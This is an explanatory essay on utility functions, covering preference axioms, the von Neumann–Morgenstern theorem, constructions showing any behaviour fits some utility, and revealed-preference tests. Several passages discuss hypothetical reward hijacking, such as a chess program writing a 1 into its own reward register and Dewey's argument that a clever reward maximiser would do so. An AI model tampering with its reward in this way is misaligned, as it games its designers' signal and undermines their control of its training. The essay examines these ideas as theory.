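# Utility functions for evolved and designed agents: notation, idealisation or mechanism

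## What is a utility function, and what would it mean to have one?

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists use utility functions to describe how people choose among goods and risks. Biologists write similar ones for foraging animals, usually linking them to reproductive success, and AI researchers use them to specify which results a machine should bring about and which it should avoid. The mathematics is much the same across fields, but people use it to make different claims. An economist may mean only that a person's choices are consistent, while a neuroscientist may mean that a measurable quantity in the brain produces those choices.

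### From a ranking to numbers

An outcome is whatever the agent ends up with, such as a meal, a finished game of chess or a state of the world, described in as much detail as the problem needs. A preference is a comparison between two outcomes, in which the agent favours one or is indifferent. For an agent that acts more than once, a history is the whole sequence of its actions and observations, or of states of the world, and a policy is a rule that fixes what it does in every situation it could meet. A policy and an environment together produce histories, so a theorist may treat whole histories as the outcomes and rank those. But finer outcomes make it easier to find a utility function that fits whatever the agent did, and some writers hold that any behaviour at all fits one.

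Suppose a crow prefers fish to berries, berries to grain, and fish to grain. One way to assign a number to each meal is to count how many of the three it is at least as good as. Fish gets 3, berries 2 and grain 1. This method works for any finite list of outcomes if the preferences are complete (the crow can compare any two) and transitive (if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C). No numbers could represent the crow's preferences if it preferred grain to fish and kept its other two preferences, because they would have to satisfy u(fish) > u(berries) > u(grain) > u(fish).

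Only the order of the numbers matters here. The assignment 100, 2 and −7 describes the same preferences, and so do the cubes of the original numbers. In general, if f is any strictly increasing function, f(u(x)) is larger than f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) is larger than u(y). Economists call utility of this kind ordinal. With ordinal utility, it is meaningless to ask whether the step from grain to berries is bigger than the step from berries to fish, because the two steps are equal in the first assignment and very unequal in the second.

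### Gambles and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Choices between gambles supply the missing information. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out how in 1944. In *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, Robson and Robalino (2025) give the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as an example of the "creationist" approach to preferences, in which the theorist proposes abstract axioms, judges their plausibility and derives the consequences for choice, without explaining where the preferences came from.

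A gamble is a list of outcomes with known probabilities, and a sure outcome is a gamble with probability one. There are four axioms.

1. Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
2. Transitivity: if it likes gamble A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B. Nothing is so good or so bad that no probability could offset it.
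4. Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin.

The argument for independence is that the side of the coin that gives C yields the same outcome whichever gamble the agent chooses, so only the other side should affect the choice, and on that side the agent prefers A. Independence is the most contested of the four as a description of people, who often violate it in choice problems that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s.

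An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, meaning the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The crow shows how the numbers come out. Set u(fish) = 1 and u(grain) = 0. Now offer the crow a choice between berries for certain and a gamble that yields fish with probability p and grain otherwise. At p = 0.9 it gambles and at p = 0.5 it keeps the berries. Somewhere in between it is indifferent, say at p = 0.7, and then

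u(berries) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The two end points were arbitrary, so u is unique only up to a positive scale factor and a shift. Multiply everything by 10 and add 5, and the utilities become 15, 12 and 5. The gamble is then worth 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12, still the same as the berries. Squaring the original utilities keeps their order but changes the predictions. Berries would get 0.49, and we would wrongly predict that the crow prefers a 60 per cent chance of fish to sure berries.

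We derive the numbers from the crow's preferences, without claiming that the crow calculates anything. The 0.7 does not measure how much the crow enjoys berries, because a crow with a moderate taste for berries and a strong dislike of risk could produce the same figure as a crow with a stronger taste and no dislike of risk. Different crows' scales have no common unit, so one crow's 0.7 is not comparable with another's. The theorem takes the probabilities as given, but in 1954 Leonard Savage extended the approach to agents with their own subjective probabilities.

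### Fitness, reward, value function and utility

Writers on evolved and designed agents often confuse four quantities. The examples of a foraging crow and a program that learns chess by playing make it possible to distinguish them.

| Quantity | What it is | Foraging crow | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | A measure of reproductive success, in the simplest case the expected number of offspring | Expected number of chicks, given how the crow feeds and lives | None in the biological sense; the nearest analogue is how many copies of a version engineers keep |
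| Reward | The number a learning agent receives at each step and learns from | A signal in the brain when it swallows food | 1 on winning, 0 at every other step |
| Value function | The total future reward expected from a given state under a given policy | Food signals to come, if it goes on foraging as it does now | The chance of winning from this position, given how it plays |
| Utility | A number for each outcome, higher for a preferred one | A ranking of meals, or of whole days | A ranking of finished games |

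The difference between reward and value is easiest to see in the middle of a task. When the program sacrifices its queen, the reward at that step is 0, as it is at nearly every step, but the value of its position may jump from 0.5 to 0.9. Similarly, a crow flying across a bare field towards the shore eats nothing on the way, but its prospects of eating improve as it gets closer.

Fitness and reward can differ. For example, a sweet fruit without nutrients would trigger the crow's food signal but add nothing to its expected number of chicks. They also work on different timescales. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a proposal by Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, that divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which changes with experience, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which sets the reward signals. In this proposal, natural selection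 shapes the steering subsystem over generations, and the steering subsystem trains the learning subsystem within one lifetime. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* similarly treats a wide range of systems as nested optimisation processes.

The relation between fitness and utility is closer, and so easier to get wrong. In a model that Robson and Robalino use, an animal divides its time among several foods and chooses a place to look for each. Offspring arrive at a rate λ(π₁p₁, π₂p₂, …), where πᵢ is the share of time it spends on food i and pᵢ is the chance of finding that food at the chosen place. The rate λ is fitness, measured as a flow. The animal can see where the berries are this week, which changes too fast for selection to track, but it cannot easily see how a balanced diet affects its offspring in the long run. One good design is therefore an animal with λ built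 in as its utility function and a drive to maximise it. Fitness and utility then share a formula, but fitness is the rate at which the animal produces offspring, while utility is what it pursues. If a change of climate altered the effect of each food on offspring, the fitness function would change at once, but the animal would go on maximising the old one.

Reward and utility can differ in machines. Suppose the chess program found a way to write a 1 into the register that holds its reward. An agent that ranked histories by total reward would rate this as highly as checkmate, but an agent whose utility depended on the position on the board would not. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* distinguishes reinforcement learning agents, "whose only goal is to maximize expected reward" and which may therefore hijack their own reward, from a hypothetical future design with a utility function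 over states of affairs. However, the definition of reward does not imply that reinforcement learning agents have this goal. Reward adjusts an agent's behaviour during learning, and what the adjusted agent then pursues is an empirical question.

Part of the confusion arises because the value of a position equals its expected utility when the program's utility is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The two are no longer equal when the program's utility, or its designer's, also depends on something the reward leaves out, such as how quickly the program wins.

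### Three readings

Suppose a biologist reports that the crow has the utilities 1, 0.7 and 0. She may mean only that these numbers are a handy way to record what the crow has chosen so far. On this reading, utility is notation, and the function only relabels behaviour. If the crow takes grain over fish tomorrow, the biologist splits the outcome into "grain on a cold morning" and "grain on a warm one" and fits the numbers again. Since no observation could count against the function, none supports it in the ordinary sense. The refitting shows that the function is mere notation, because the biologist responds to every surprising choice by changing the function and never counts it as a failed prediction.

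She may instead mean utility as idealisation, the claim that the function compactly predicts choices the crow has yet to make, whatever happens inside the crow. From the single figure 0.7 she can predict that the crow will prefer an even chance of fish to a 60 per cent chance of berries, with grain as the alternative in both, because 0.5 is more than 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If nobody has offered the crow that pair before, the prediction can fail. A run of successes would be evidence for her claim, provided that she fitted few numbers and that simpler rules, such as "take the nearest food" or "repeat whatever worked last time", predicted the choices less well. It is disputed whether predictive success is enough without any account of the machinery.

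Utility as mechanism is the claim that the agent computes a quantity that drives its choices. Good predictions cannot establish this on their own, because a crow with a long list of habits might choose in the same way. Establishing it requires finding a signal inside the agent that varies with the value of the options, appears before the choice, and changes the choice when an experimenter changes the signal. The intervention matters most, because without it the signal might be a by-product of whatever determines the choice. Programs are easier to test than crows, since an engineer can overwrite a number in memory and see whether the program's choice changes.

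An agent can also have the mechanism without fitting the idealisation. If it computes utility noisily enough, it may choose fish over berries on Monday and berries over fish on Tuesday, and no fixed utility function will predict both choices.

The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson proposed a different classification in 2024, which Robson and Robalino set out. Representational utility is an analytical device for describing behaviour and has no existence of its own. It culminates in the theory of revealed preference, which infers an agent's preferences only from its choices. Substantive utility exists concretely, as neural activity that drives choice. Robson and Samuelson more tentatively proposed a third class, hedonic utility, which is substantive utility that can also be interpreted as pleasure or feeling. Substantive utility is also representational, so the three classes are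 nested.

Substantive utility is the mechanism reading applied to brains, and it extends easily to a program's memory. Representational utility is broad, covering both notation and idealisation. It includes revealed preference theory, which can be wrong about a consumer because some patterns of purchases would break its axioms, but also a function that its author refits after every surprise, which cannot be wrong about anything. The hedonic class raises a question about experience that the three readings don't address, since a chess program could compute a number and act on it without feeling anything.

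Economists had reasons for retreating to the representational class. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century philosopher, wanted to weigh one person's welfare against another's and thought pleasure would make the comparison possible. Later economists argued from Occam's razor that if a theory of demand needs only choices, pleasure is a redundant hypothesis. Robson and Robalino reply that the substantive view is useful because it gives a reason to expect utility to adapt to circumstances, which consistency axioms alone do not. Their reason is that neural activity is noisy and noise leads to mistaken choices. This is a fair reply, but it makes the nesting of the classes a little less strict, because a noisy quantity that drives choice will represent the agent's tendencies but misdescribe some of its actual choices.

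### An exchange from 2015

In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jacob Cannell (2015) argued that the brain acquires its significant mental algorithms through general-purpose learning, with little innate beyond the learning and reward machinery. He defined an untrained learner of this kind by a prior over possible models, an initial utility function and a learning algorithm. He described the utility function as the "reward system", and added in the comments that the brain in practice encodes it more directly as a value function. The phrase "utility function" thus covered three of the four quantities in the table, and a long argument followed.

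Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who had attacked well-known doomsday scenarios in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, objected to the whole framework. He wrote that nobody had shown that one can define a utility function over the world so that maximising it picks out all and only the intelligent actions. According to Loosemore, whose account is the only one in the thread, he once put this to Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, an idealised reward-maximising agent, and Hutter agreed that there was no proof. Another commenter took a middle position, arguing that theorems show agents with consistent preferences can be described by a utility function, and that although humans manage without literally having one, giving one to a machine is not obviously a bad idea.

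A commenter defending the post wrote that an evolved creature's utility function can be linked to long-term reproductive fitness, and that for a designed agent one can conceptually rate all possible futures and roughly derive a value function from the ratings. The commenter called utility "just a mathematical abstraction of the notion of X is better than Y" and not worth arguing about, but also claimed that utility-based agents had proved themselves in the real world. These claims conflict, because engineering success could not confirm utility if it were merely an abstraction of "better than". If success does confirm it, then utility involves a further claim that can be argued about.

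Loosemore addressed the engineering claim by reporting that, at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence the year before, several people who built working systems had agreed that utility-based designs were "generally not used, except as a small component of a larger mechanism". This is evidence from only a few people, and it concerns only mechanism, since a system with no utility function in its code might still choose as if it had one. The defender replied that nearly all recent machine learning systems learn by optimising an objective function, and cited the agent that the company DeepMind had trained to play Atari video games. This is true of the training, but it doesn't establish whether the trained system computes anything like a utility when it acts. The defender also conceded that the brain does not appear to have a simple single-scale utility of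 the von Neumann–Morgenstern kind, and described a conception of utility loose enough to include "whatever it is the brain is doing", which makes utility a notation rather than a mechanism.

One participant in the same thread had already called the quarrel a verbal confusion. This commenter argued that people use a broad definition to defend the claim that every agent has a utility function, then draw conclusions about AI danger that need a narrower one, on which the function is explicitly coded, or fixed, or full of detailed goals. That is a good diagnosis, but a factual question remains even after everyone agrees on definitions. Loosemore came closest to it in a remark about reinforcement learning. He distinguished describing a system as if good results strengthened the actions that led to them from claiming that a mechanism inside it explicitly represents actions, outcomes and numerical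 links between them, and runs the behaviour by adjusting those links. Ptolemy's epicycles described the motions of the planets well, though no planet rides on an epicycle. Similarly, the crow's 0.7 could accurately describe every choice the crow makes without being represented in its brain. If a chess program stores its estimated chance of winning and uses it to pick moves, an engineer can confirm this by inspecting the program.

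## Can any behaviour be described as maximising a utility?

Any behaviour can be described as maximising a utility if whoever describes it is free to decide what counts as an outcome. The proof takes a few lines, but people have disagreed about whether it shows that utility functions apply to everything or that they can be empty.

### Dewey's construction

*Learning What to Value* (Daniel Dewey, 2011) compares several designs for extremely intelligent machines. Dewey argued that one of them, a reward maximiser, would hijack its own reward if it were clever enough. Another, an observation-utility maximiser, scores whole histories of actions and observations with its own utility function and picks the action with the highest expected score. In a draft of the paper, Dewey showed that this second design has no characteristic behaviour, because every possible agent is equivalent to some observation-utility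 maximiser.

Take any agent whose action at each step depends only on what has happened so far, and call its policy Act. If yₙ is the agent's nth action and xₙ is the observation that follows it, then

yₙ = Act(y₁x₁ y₂x₂ … yₙ₋₁xₙ₋₁).

Now define a utility function over complete histories:

U(history) = 1 if yₙ = Act(y₁x₁ … yₙ₋₁xₙ₋₁) for every n, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the agent has followed Act up to now. If it takes the action that Act returns, and keeps doing so, the history will score 1 however the environment responds. If it takes any other action, the history will contain a mismatch and score 0 whatever happens afterwards. The expected utility is therefore 1 for Act's action and 0 for every alternative, regardless of the probabilities of different observations, so an agent that maximises U does exactly what the original agent does.

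For example, a chess program that always plays the legal move that comes first in alphabetical order would lose nearly every game. Dewey's function gives 1 to every game in which all the program's moves were alphabetically first and 0 to every other game, regardless of who wins. The program therefore gets the maximum utility in every game it plays, including those it loses.

An even simpler function gives every history 0. All actions then tie for best, so every agent maximises it. A utility claim can exclude some behaviour only if we rule this function out, by treating at least some choices as strict preferences. Dewey's function meets this requirement, since the agent's actual behaviour is the only behaviour that maximises it. But it contains no information beyond the policy. We can compute the score of any history from Act, and we can recover Act from the scores by checking which next action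 still allows a score of 1.

### The quarrel on LessWrong

Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the proof. He had argued for years that a utility maximiser can mimic any computable agent, and he now told people who denied that humans have utility functions that they were wrong. He called utility functions a universal modelling tool, and pointed out that nobody faults a computer model of a bridge for containing bits where the bridge has atoms. He also thought a common format would let us compare a person's utility function with a machine's, or ask how well either would hold up in a new environment.

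Tyler's most persistent critic named the construction the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. The constructed maximiser runs a copy of the original agent to get an action, labels that action 1, and then performs the action labelled 1. The critic objected that it would behave the same way without the labelling. Tyler replied that the proof needs the labelling because that is what makes the agent a utility maximiser. The critic answered that adding labels no more makes an agent a utility maximiser than sticking a hamburger on a car makes it a hamburger-based car.

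Tyler was right that the function exists. The critic overstated the case in saying that it can be calculated only in hindsight, because anyone who already knows the agent's policy can calculate it in advance. But that person could also predict the agent without it. This undermines the use Tyler had in mind, since comparing a person's Dewey function with a machine's would mean comparing complete lists of what each would do. Another commenter objected that crystal spheres can reproduce the motions of the planets but take longer to describe than Newton's laws, and that a utility function that reproduced everything a person does might similarly be no simpler than the person's brain. The next section covers measures of simplicity that can make this objection precise.

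One participant noticed that the construction was missing from what looked like a later version of the paper. Dewey had mentioned having to cut four pages for the conference, so the construction may have been removed only to save space.

Tyler also argued that reward maximisers are just as flexible. If you could choose a powerful learner's reward function and give it false memories of training, you could get it to produce any finite sequence of actions that did not destroy it. He therefore doubted that Dewey's two designs would behave differently. In an online discussion of the draft (Welch and Tyler, 2011), Curt Welch complained that Dewey had written a whole paper about reinforcement learning machines without mentioning reinforcement learning. Dewey answered on LessWrong that a reward maximiser has a motive to hijack its reward, but a utility maximiser has little reason to alter its utility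 function, because it judges every future by the function it has now. This is a real difference between mechanisms, but we can't detect it by showing that a utility function fits what an agent did, because some utility function always will.

### Shah's twitching robot

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a similar construction against the argument that a very capable agent would have no exploitable inconsistencies in its choices, that it must therefore look like an expected utility maximiser, and that expected utility maximisers are dangerous. Shah's function scores each step separately, with U(h, a) equal to 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. His best-known example is a robot that constantly twitches, which he later specified as a random number generator connected to motors. The robot scores 1 at every step, so it is a perfect utility maximiser.

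Adding up a score for each step creates a problem if a run can end early. Suppose a policy walks a robot off a cliff at step 3 of a possible 100. A robot that obeys the policy earns 3 points, but one that disobeys only at the edge could earn 99. A commenter suggested giving 0 to every step after the first departure from the policy, which has the same effect as Dewey's all-or-nothing scoring. Shah replied that he had assumed runs that never end, where either version works.

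Shah concluded from the twitching robot that we can't infer that a system has goals just because it fits expected utility maximisation, since every system fits and some have no goals. He relied on intuition for what counts as goal-directed, which leaves many cases unclear, but a robot driven by random numbers clearly isn't. He still thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems, for empirical reasons about people and what they want machines to do. He also expected a system that explicitly represents its utility function to behave as if it had goals most of the time, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple. Some of his critics replied that training and competition push agents towards caring about outcomes, a claim that belongs with the coherence arguments discussed later.

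Shah also used constructed functions to question the claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to catastrophe. If a function that gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest is changed to also give 1 to one history in which he needlessly stubs his toe, it becomes slightly wrong, but the worst result is that he stubs his toe. The claim is plausible only for functions that are wrong about something general, such as whether people care if their experiences are real.

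### A cycle of choices

Redescribing the outcomes can also rescue choices that look inconsistent. Suppose an agent picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. As with a crow that ranked its meals in a circle, no utility function on {A, B, C} fits. But suppose we include the rejected alternative in the description of each outcome. There are now six outcomes, and this function fits:

- u(A when B was on offer) = 1 and u(B when A was on offer) = 0
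- u(B when C was on offer) = 1 and u(C when B was on offer) = 0
- u(C when A was on offer) = 1 and u(A when C was on offer) = 0

Once the outcomes are redescribed, each appears in only one choice, so no choice constrains any other. The three pairwise choices among A, B and C can turn out in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. A strict ranking of A, B and C allows six of these and excludes the cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) and its reverse, while a utility function over the redescribed outcomes allows all eight.

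If the agent had picked A over B, B over C and A over C, the ranking would predict that it takes A when offered all three options at once. The redescribed function makes no prediction, because "A when B and C were on offer" is a new outcome with no number yet. There are 24 possible patterns of choice across the three pairs and the three-way choice. The ranking allows six of them, and the redescription allows them all.

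Philosophers call this move fine individuation, and it is sometimes justified. A guest might take the small slice of cake when the plate holds a small and a medium one, but take the medium slice when there is also a large one. No ranking of sizes fits both choices, but they make sense if we treat "taking the biggest slice on the plate" as an outcome the guest dislikes because of how it looks to others. Unlike the redescription of the cycle, this one makes new predictions, for example that the guest will take the biggest slice when nobody is watching.

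### What restores content

The simplest remedy is to list the outcomes before watching the agent and keep the list fixed. If the list is A, B and C, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is not maximising a utility, and redescribing the outcomes to avoid that conclusion would change the list. But the list must be short enough for outcomes to recur. If an agent chooses between £1 and £1.01, then between £1.02 and £1.03, and never sees the same sum twice, any choices fit some utility function of money. Economists usually add the assumption that more money is better, which rules out choosing the smaller sum.

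If we add the time of the choice as a variable that affects the value of money, no set of choices made at different times is inconsistent. One LessWrong commenter was willing, as a last resort, to say that a person had a strong preference for sneezing at 3:15:03 pm on 8 October 2011. The mathematics does not determine which variables to allow, but knowledge of the agent often does. For a bacterium swimming in search of food, the obvious variables are the food it gains and the energy it uses. When another commenter raised this case, Shah agreed that utility claims about a particular system can have content, and said he was criticising the abstract argument that assumes nothing about the system. Economists have an exact test, known as GARP, of whether any sensible utility function fits the choices of shoppers with a budget.

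Utility can instead depend on the state of the world at a given time rather than the whole history. Suppose a robot can reach either the kitchen or the garden from two doors, and it always goes to the kitchen from the north door and to the garden from the south door. If utility depends only on the room it ends up in, neither room can have strictly higher utility than the other in both cases as the behaviour requires, so this restriction excludes the robot's behaviour. A function of histories can fit it, because "came in by the north door and went to the kitchen" counts as a separate outcome. But a state can also contain a record of the history, such as muddy footprints by the north door, or a clock if the robot used the doors at different times. For this reason, one of Shah's critics asked for states that contain no log of the agent's actions. The restriction also rules out some reasonable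 preferences. Someone may care whether a person earned a sum of money or stole it, even if the world looks the same afterwards. Shah replied that we need a reason to think an AI system cares about states at all, and that the argument would depend on that reason.

We can also ask what the agent would do in situations that did not occur. This excludes functions that someone fits to a single run and then refits after every surprise. It also distinguishes between functions that fit past behaviour equally well. After a day of twitching, we might say that Shah's robot wants to twitch as much as possible, or merely that it scores 1 for doing whatever its circuit makes it do. A robot that wanted to twitch and understood its situation would go to a charger when its battery ran low, whereas the random circuit would twitch until it stopped. That behaviour would rule out the first description but not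 the second, which fits anything the robot does. Shah said that if the robot broke down, it must have been maximising a function that gave 1 to breaking at that exact moment.

One commenter thought that specifying an agent's behaviour in every possible situation would weaken the construction, and Shah agreed that utility maximisation is then not vacuous. He conceded more than he had to, because his function and Dewey's both start from a complete policy, which already covers situations that never arise. As long as the outcomes are whole histories, every complete policy maximises some utility function. Hypothetical choices test whether an agent maximises a utility only when the same outcomes recur in different situations, as the kitchen and the garden do.

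Gambles add a constraint that rankings cannot supply. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs to choose between but infinitely many gambles, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that ten numbers settle all of those choices. Allais's problem shows how an agent can fail. Many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. Set the utility of nothing at 0, and write u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of £1 million and £5 million. The first preference requires

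u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁, so 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅,

and the second requires 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁. No utility function over sums of money can satisfy both.

Redescription can get around this too. Suppose that "nothing, after turning down a certain million" is worse than plain nothing, with a utility of −2. If u₁ = 1 and u₅ = 1.2, the sure million is worth 1 and the alternative gamble 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.02 = 0.99, while in the other choice the 10 per cent chance is worth 0.12 and the 11 per cent chance 0.11. Both preferences now fit. As with the cake, this is a respectable theory only if the same regret predicts choices in other gambles without being adjusted each time. Dewey's function needs no such adjustment, because every history in which the agent keeps to its policy scores 1, whichever gamble it takes and whatever the odds.

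## What separates an informative utility description from an empty one?

A utility description is informative if it rules out many other patterns of behaviour and is shorter than a list of everything the agent does. Economists have stated the first condition exactly for shoppers with a budget, and AI researchers have tried to make the second exact. A description can meet both conditions and still leave open what happens inside the agent.

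### A test for shoppers

Suppose a shopper has £84 a week to spend on apples and bread. In the first week a bag of apples costs £3 and a loaf costs £4, and in the second week the prices swap. She buys 4 bags and 18 loaves in the first week (basket A), and 18 bags and 4 loaves in the second (basket B). Each basket costs £84 in the week she buys it. But in the first week B would have cost only £70, leaving £14 for more food. If she always prefers more food to less, she must strictly prefer A to B. In the second week A would have cost £70, so she must also strictly prefer B to A. No utility function that increases with the amount of food fits both purchases.

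The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this reasoning to any number of goods and purchases. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, write pᵢ for the prices at the ith purchase and xᵢ for the basket bought. Basket xᵢ is directly revealed preferred to xⱼ if pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ, meaning that the shopper could have afforded xⱼ when she bought xᵢ. It is revealed preferred to xⱼ if a chain of these comparisons leads from xᵢ to xⱼ. Her purchases satisfy GARP if, whenever xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, xᵢ cost at least as much as xⱼ when she bought xⱼ.

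Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this condition is exactly the right one. A set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that increases with quantity fits all of them. An equivalent condition is that we can find a utility Uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ for each purchase such that, for every pair,

Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ).

Here λⱼ is roughly how much the shopper values an extra pound at purchase j. In our example the inequalities become U_A ≤ U_B − 14λ_B and U_B ≤ U_A − 14λ_A. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −14(λ_A + λ_B), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

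GARP is a pass-or-fail test, and real shoppers make small mistakes. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) therefore uses the critical cost efficiency index, which works out what the shopper could have afforded if the budget were multiplied by a factor e. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. Our shopper scores 70/84, or about 0.83. A shopper who satisfies GARP scores 1.

### How often would a random shopper pass?

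Passing GARP is good evidence of a utility function only if consumers without one would usually fail. According to *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022), the economist Gary Becker in 1962 considered consumers who choose at random along their budget lines, and Stephen Bronars used them in 1987 to measure how often such tests detect violations.

Our two budgets make a weak test because a random shopper would usually pass. The budget lines cross at 12 bags and 12 loaves. In the first week she buys anything from 0 to 28 bags and spends the rest of her money on bread. If she buys fewer than 12 bags, her basket would have been cheaper in the second week, and the chance of this is 12/28, or 3/7. By symmetry, the chance that her second basket would have been cheaper in the first week is also 3/7. She contradicts herself only if both happen, with probability 9/49, so she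 passes 40/49 of the time, or about 82 per cent. Crawford and Tian give the same figure in their two-good example.

No pair of budgets over two goods can do much better. Suppose a share s of the first line lies inside the second budget, and a share t of the second line lies inside the first. The first line reaches (1 − t)/s times as far along the apple axis as the second. Since it reaches further, s + t is less than 1, which keeps s × t below 1/4. A random shopper fails with probability s × t, and so passes more than 75 per cent of the time, whatever the prices.

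More budgets make a stronger test. A random shopper passes ten separate pairs like ours at most (40/49)¹⁰ of the time, or 13 per cent, because contradictions between purchases from different pairs can only lower the pass rate. If the two sets of prices in each pair were nearly equal, s and t would both approach a half and this upper limit would approach 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6 per cent. But the contradictions would then be trivial, because even the worst would waste only a tiny part of the budget.

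Allowing errors also weakens a test, because random choices pass it more often. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) examines whether people consider several decisions together or one at a time. Random choices pass one of its tests 9.1 per cent of the time, or 40.5 per cent if the test allows two errors.

A common correction is to subtract the random pass rate from the actual one. If 90 per cent of people pass a test that random choosers pass 82 per cent of the time, the theory scores 0.08. If 60 per cent pass a test that random choosers pass 5 per cent of the time, it scores 0.55. The result still depends on which kind of random chooser we use. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) used budgets on which 99.9 per cent of uniformly random choosers failed. It also simulated choosers by drawing at random from choices that subjects had made. Between 95.4 and 99.8 per cent of these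 failed when the choices came from people, but only 7.9 to 26.3 per cent failed when they came from the language model, presumably because the model's answers were so alike that random mixtures of them were usually consistent.

Adding goods makes the test much weaker. Crawford and Tian proved that, for a fixed number of purchases and under mild conditions on prices, the pass rate of random choosers approaches 1 exponentially fast as goods are added. A chooser can fail only if at least one basket concentrates on goods that were relatively cheap on another occasion. A random basket of many goods rarely does this, just as a long run of coin tosses rarely gives nearly all heads. In simulations with price variation matched to grocery data from Denver, random choosers who made ten purchases passed more than 90 per cent of the time with nine goods and more than 95 per cent with eleven. With fifty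 purchases, the pass rate reached 95 per cent at twenty goods.

This is a gradual version of the problem with redescribing outcomes, where every extra distinction makes a utility function easier to fit. Extra assumptions can reverse this effect. With 24 goods and ten purchases, a random chooser passes 99.96 per cent of the time. If we assume that the goods fall into six groups of four and that the utilities of the groups add up, the average pass rate falls to 0.5 per cent. An economist who assumes this makes a much stronger claim about the shopper, so a pass would be more impressive.

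### The shortest prediction

GARP needs prices and budgets, which Shah's twitching robot doesn't have. Ronny Fernandez suggested a more general criterion in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He agreed with Shah that some utility function fits the robot, but asked whether treating it as a maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. A program that models the world, works out the consequences of each possible movement and picks the one with the highest utility predicts the robot no better than a much shorter program that prints "twitch" over and over. But most of us would predict a chess program more efficiently by asking which moves help it win than by working through its code by hand.

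Fernandez had two kinds of efficiency in mind, the time a prediction takes and the length of the shortest program that makes it. The time depends on who is predicting, and the length depends on the programming language. Switching between any two given languages changes the length by at most a constant, which matters little for a long and varied record of behaviour but can exceed the difference in length between two short programs.

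Shah replied that he had suggested something similar, and that it couldn't support an argument about danger from AI. Many people's best model of a laptop is that it is pursuing a goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. Another commenter pointed out that we would have to work out how a proposed AI system behaves before we could tell whether a maximiser predicts it best, and by then we could check directly whether it deceives people. These objections limit the use of Fernandez's criterion in AI safety, but the criterion still explains why Dewey's function is empty. The function has to contain the whole policy, and the machinery for maximising it is extra.

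### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg turned a similar idea into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that connects inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. Any system fits both descriptions to some extent, so they compare how well each description predicts the system's behaviour.

1. List the possible device rules and give each a prior weight. The weighted average of their predictions gives M_d, the probability of the observed actions if the system is a device.
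2. List the possible goals and work out the best actions for each. Assume that an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and another action otherwise. Averaging over goals and values of ε gives M_g, the probability of the same actions if the system is an agent.
3. Give each hypothesis a prior probability of one half. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is M_g / (M_g + M_d).

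They tried this on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what lay directly ahead, which makes 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible rules. An agent could have one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. With so many possible rules, the device hypothesis's predictions have to be learned from the system's moves. When a situation first comes up, each of the four moves has a probability of 1/4. If the system makes the same move each time, that move's probability rises to 2/5 on the second occasion and 1/2 on the third. The agent hypothesis gives sharp predictions sooner, but only about routes to balloons.

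The table gives the negative natural logarithm of M_d and M_g for six runs. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns when it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
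| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The difference of 6.85 for the straight route means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The agent's score of 30.30 in the fifth row comes from a version of the hypothesis in which an agent can change its goal. With fixed goals, the agent scores 92.14 and the device has the better score, so the result depends on which agents the observer thought to include.

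The random run shows a different weakness. The calculation gives a probability of 0.92 that the system is a device, but only because the device hypothesis predicts the moves less badly than the alternative. Giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either hypothesis. Shah's robot also moves at random, so the calculation should allow "neither" as an answer.

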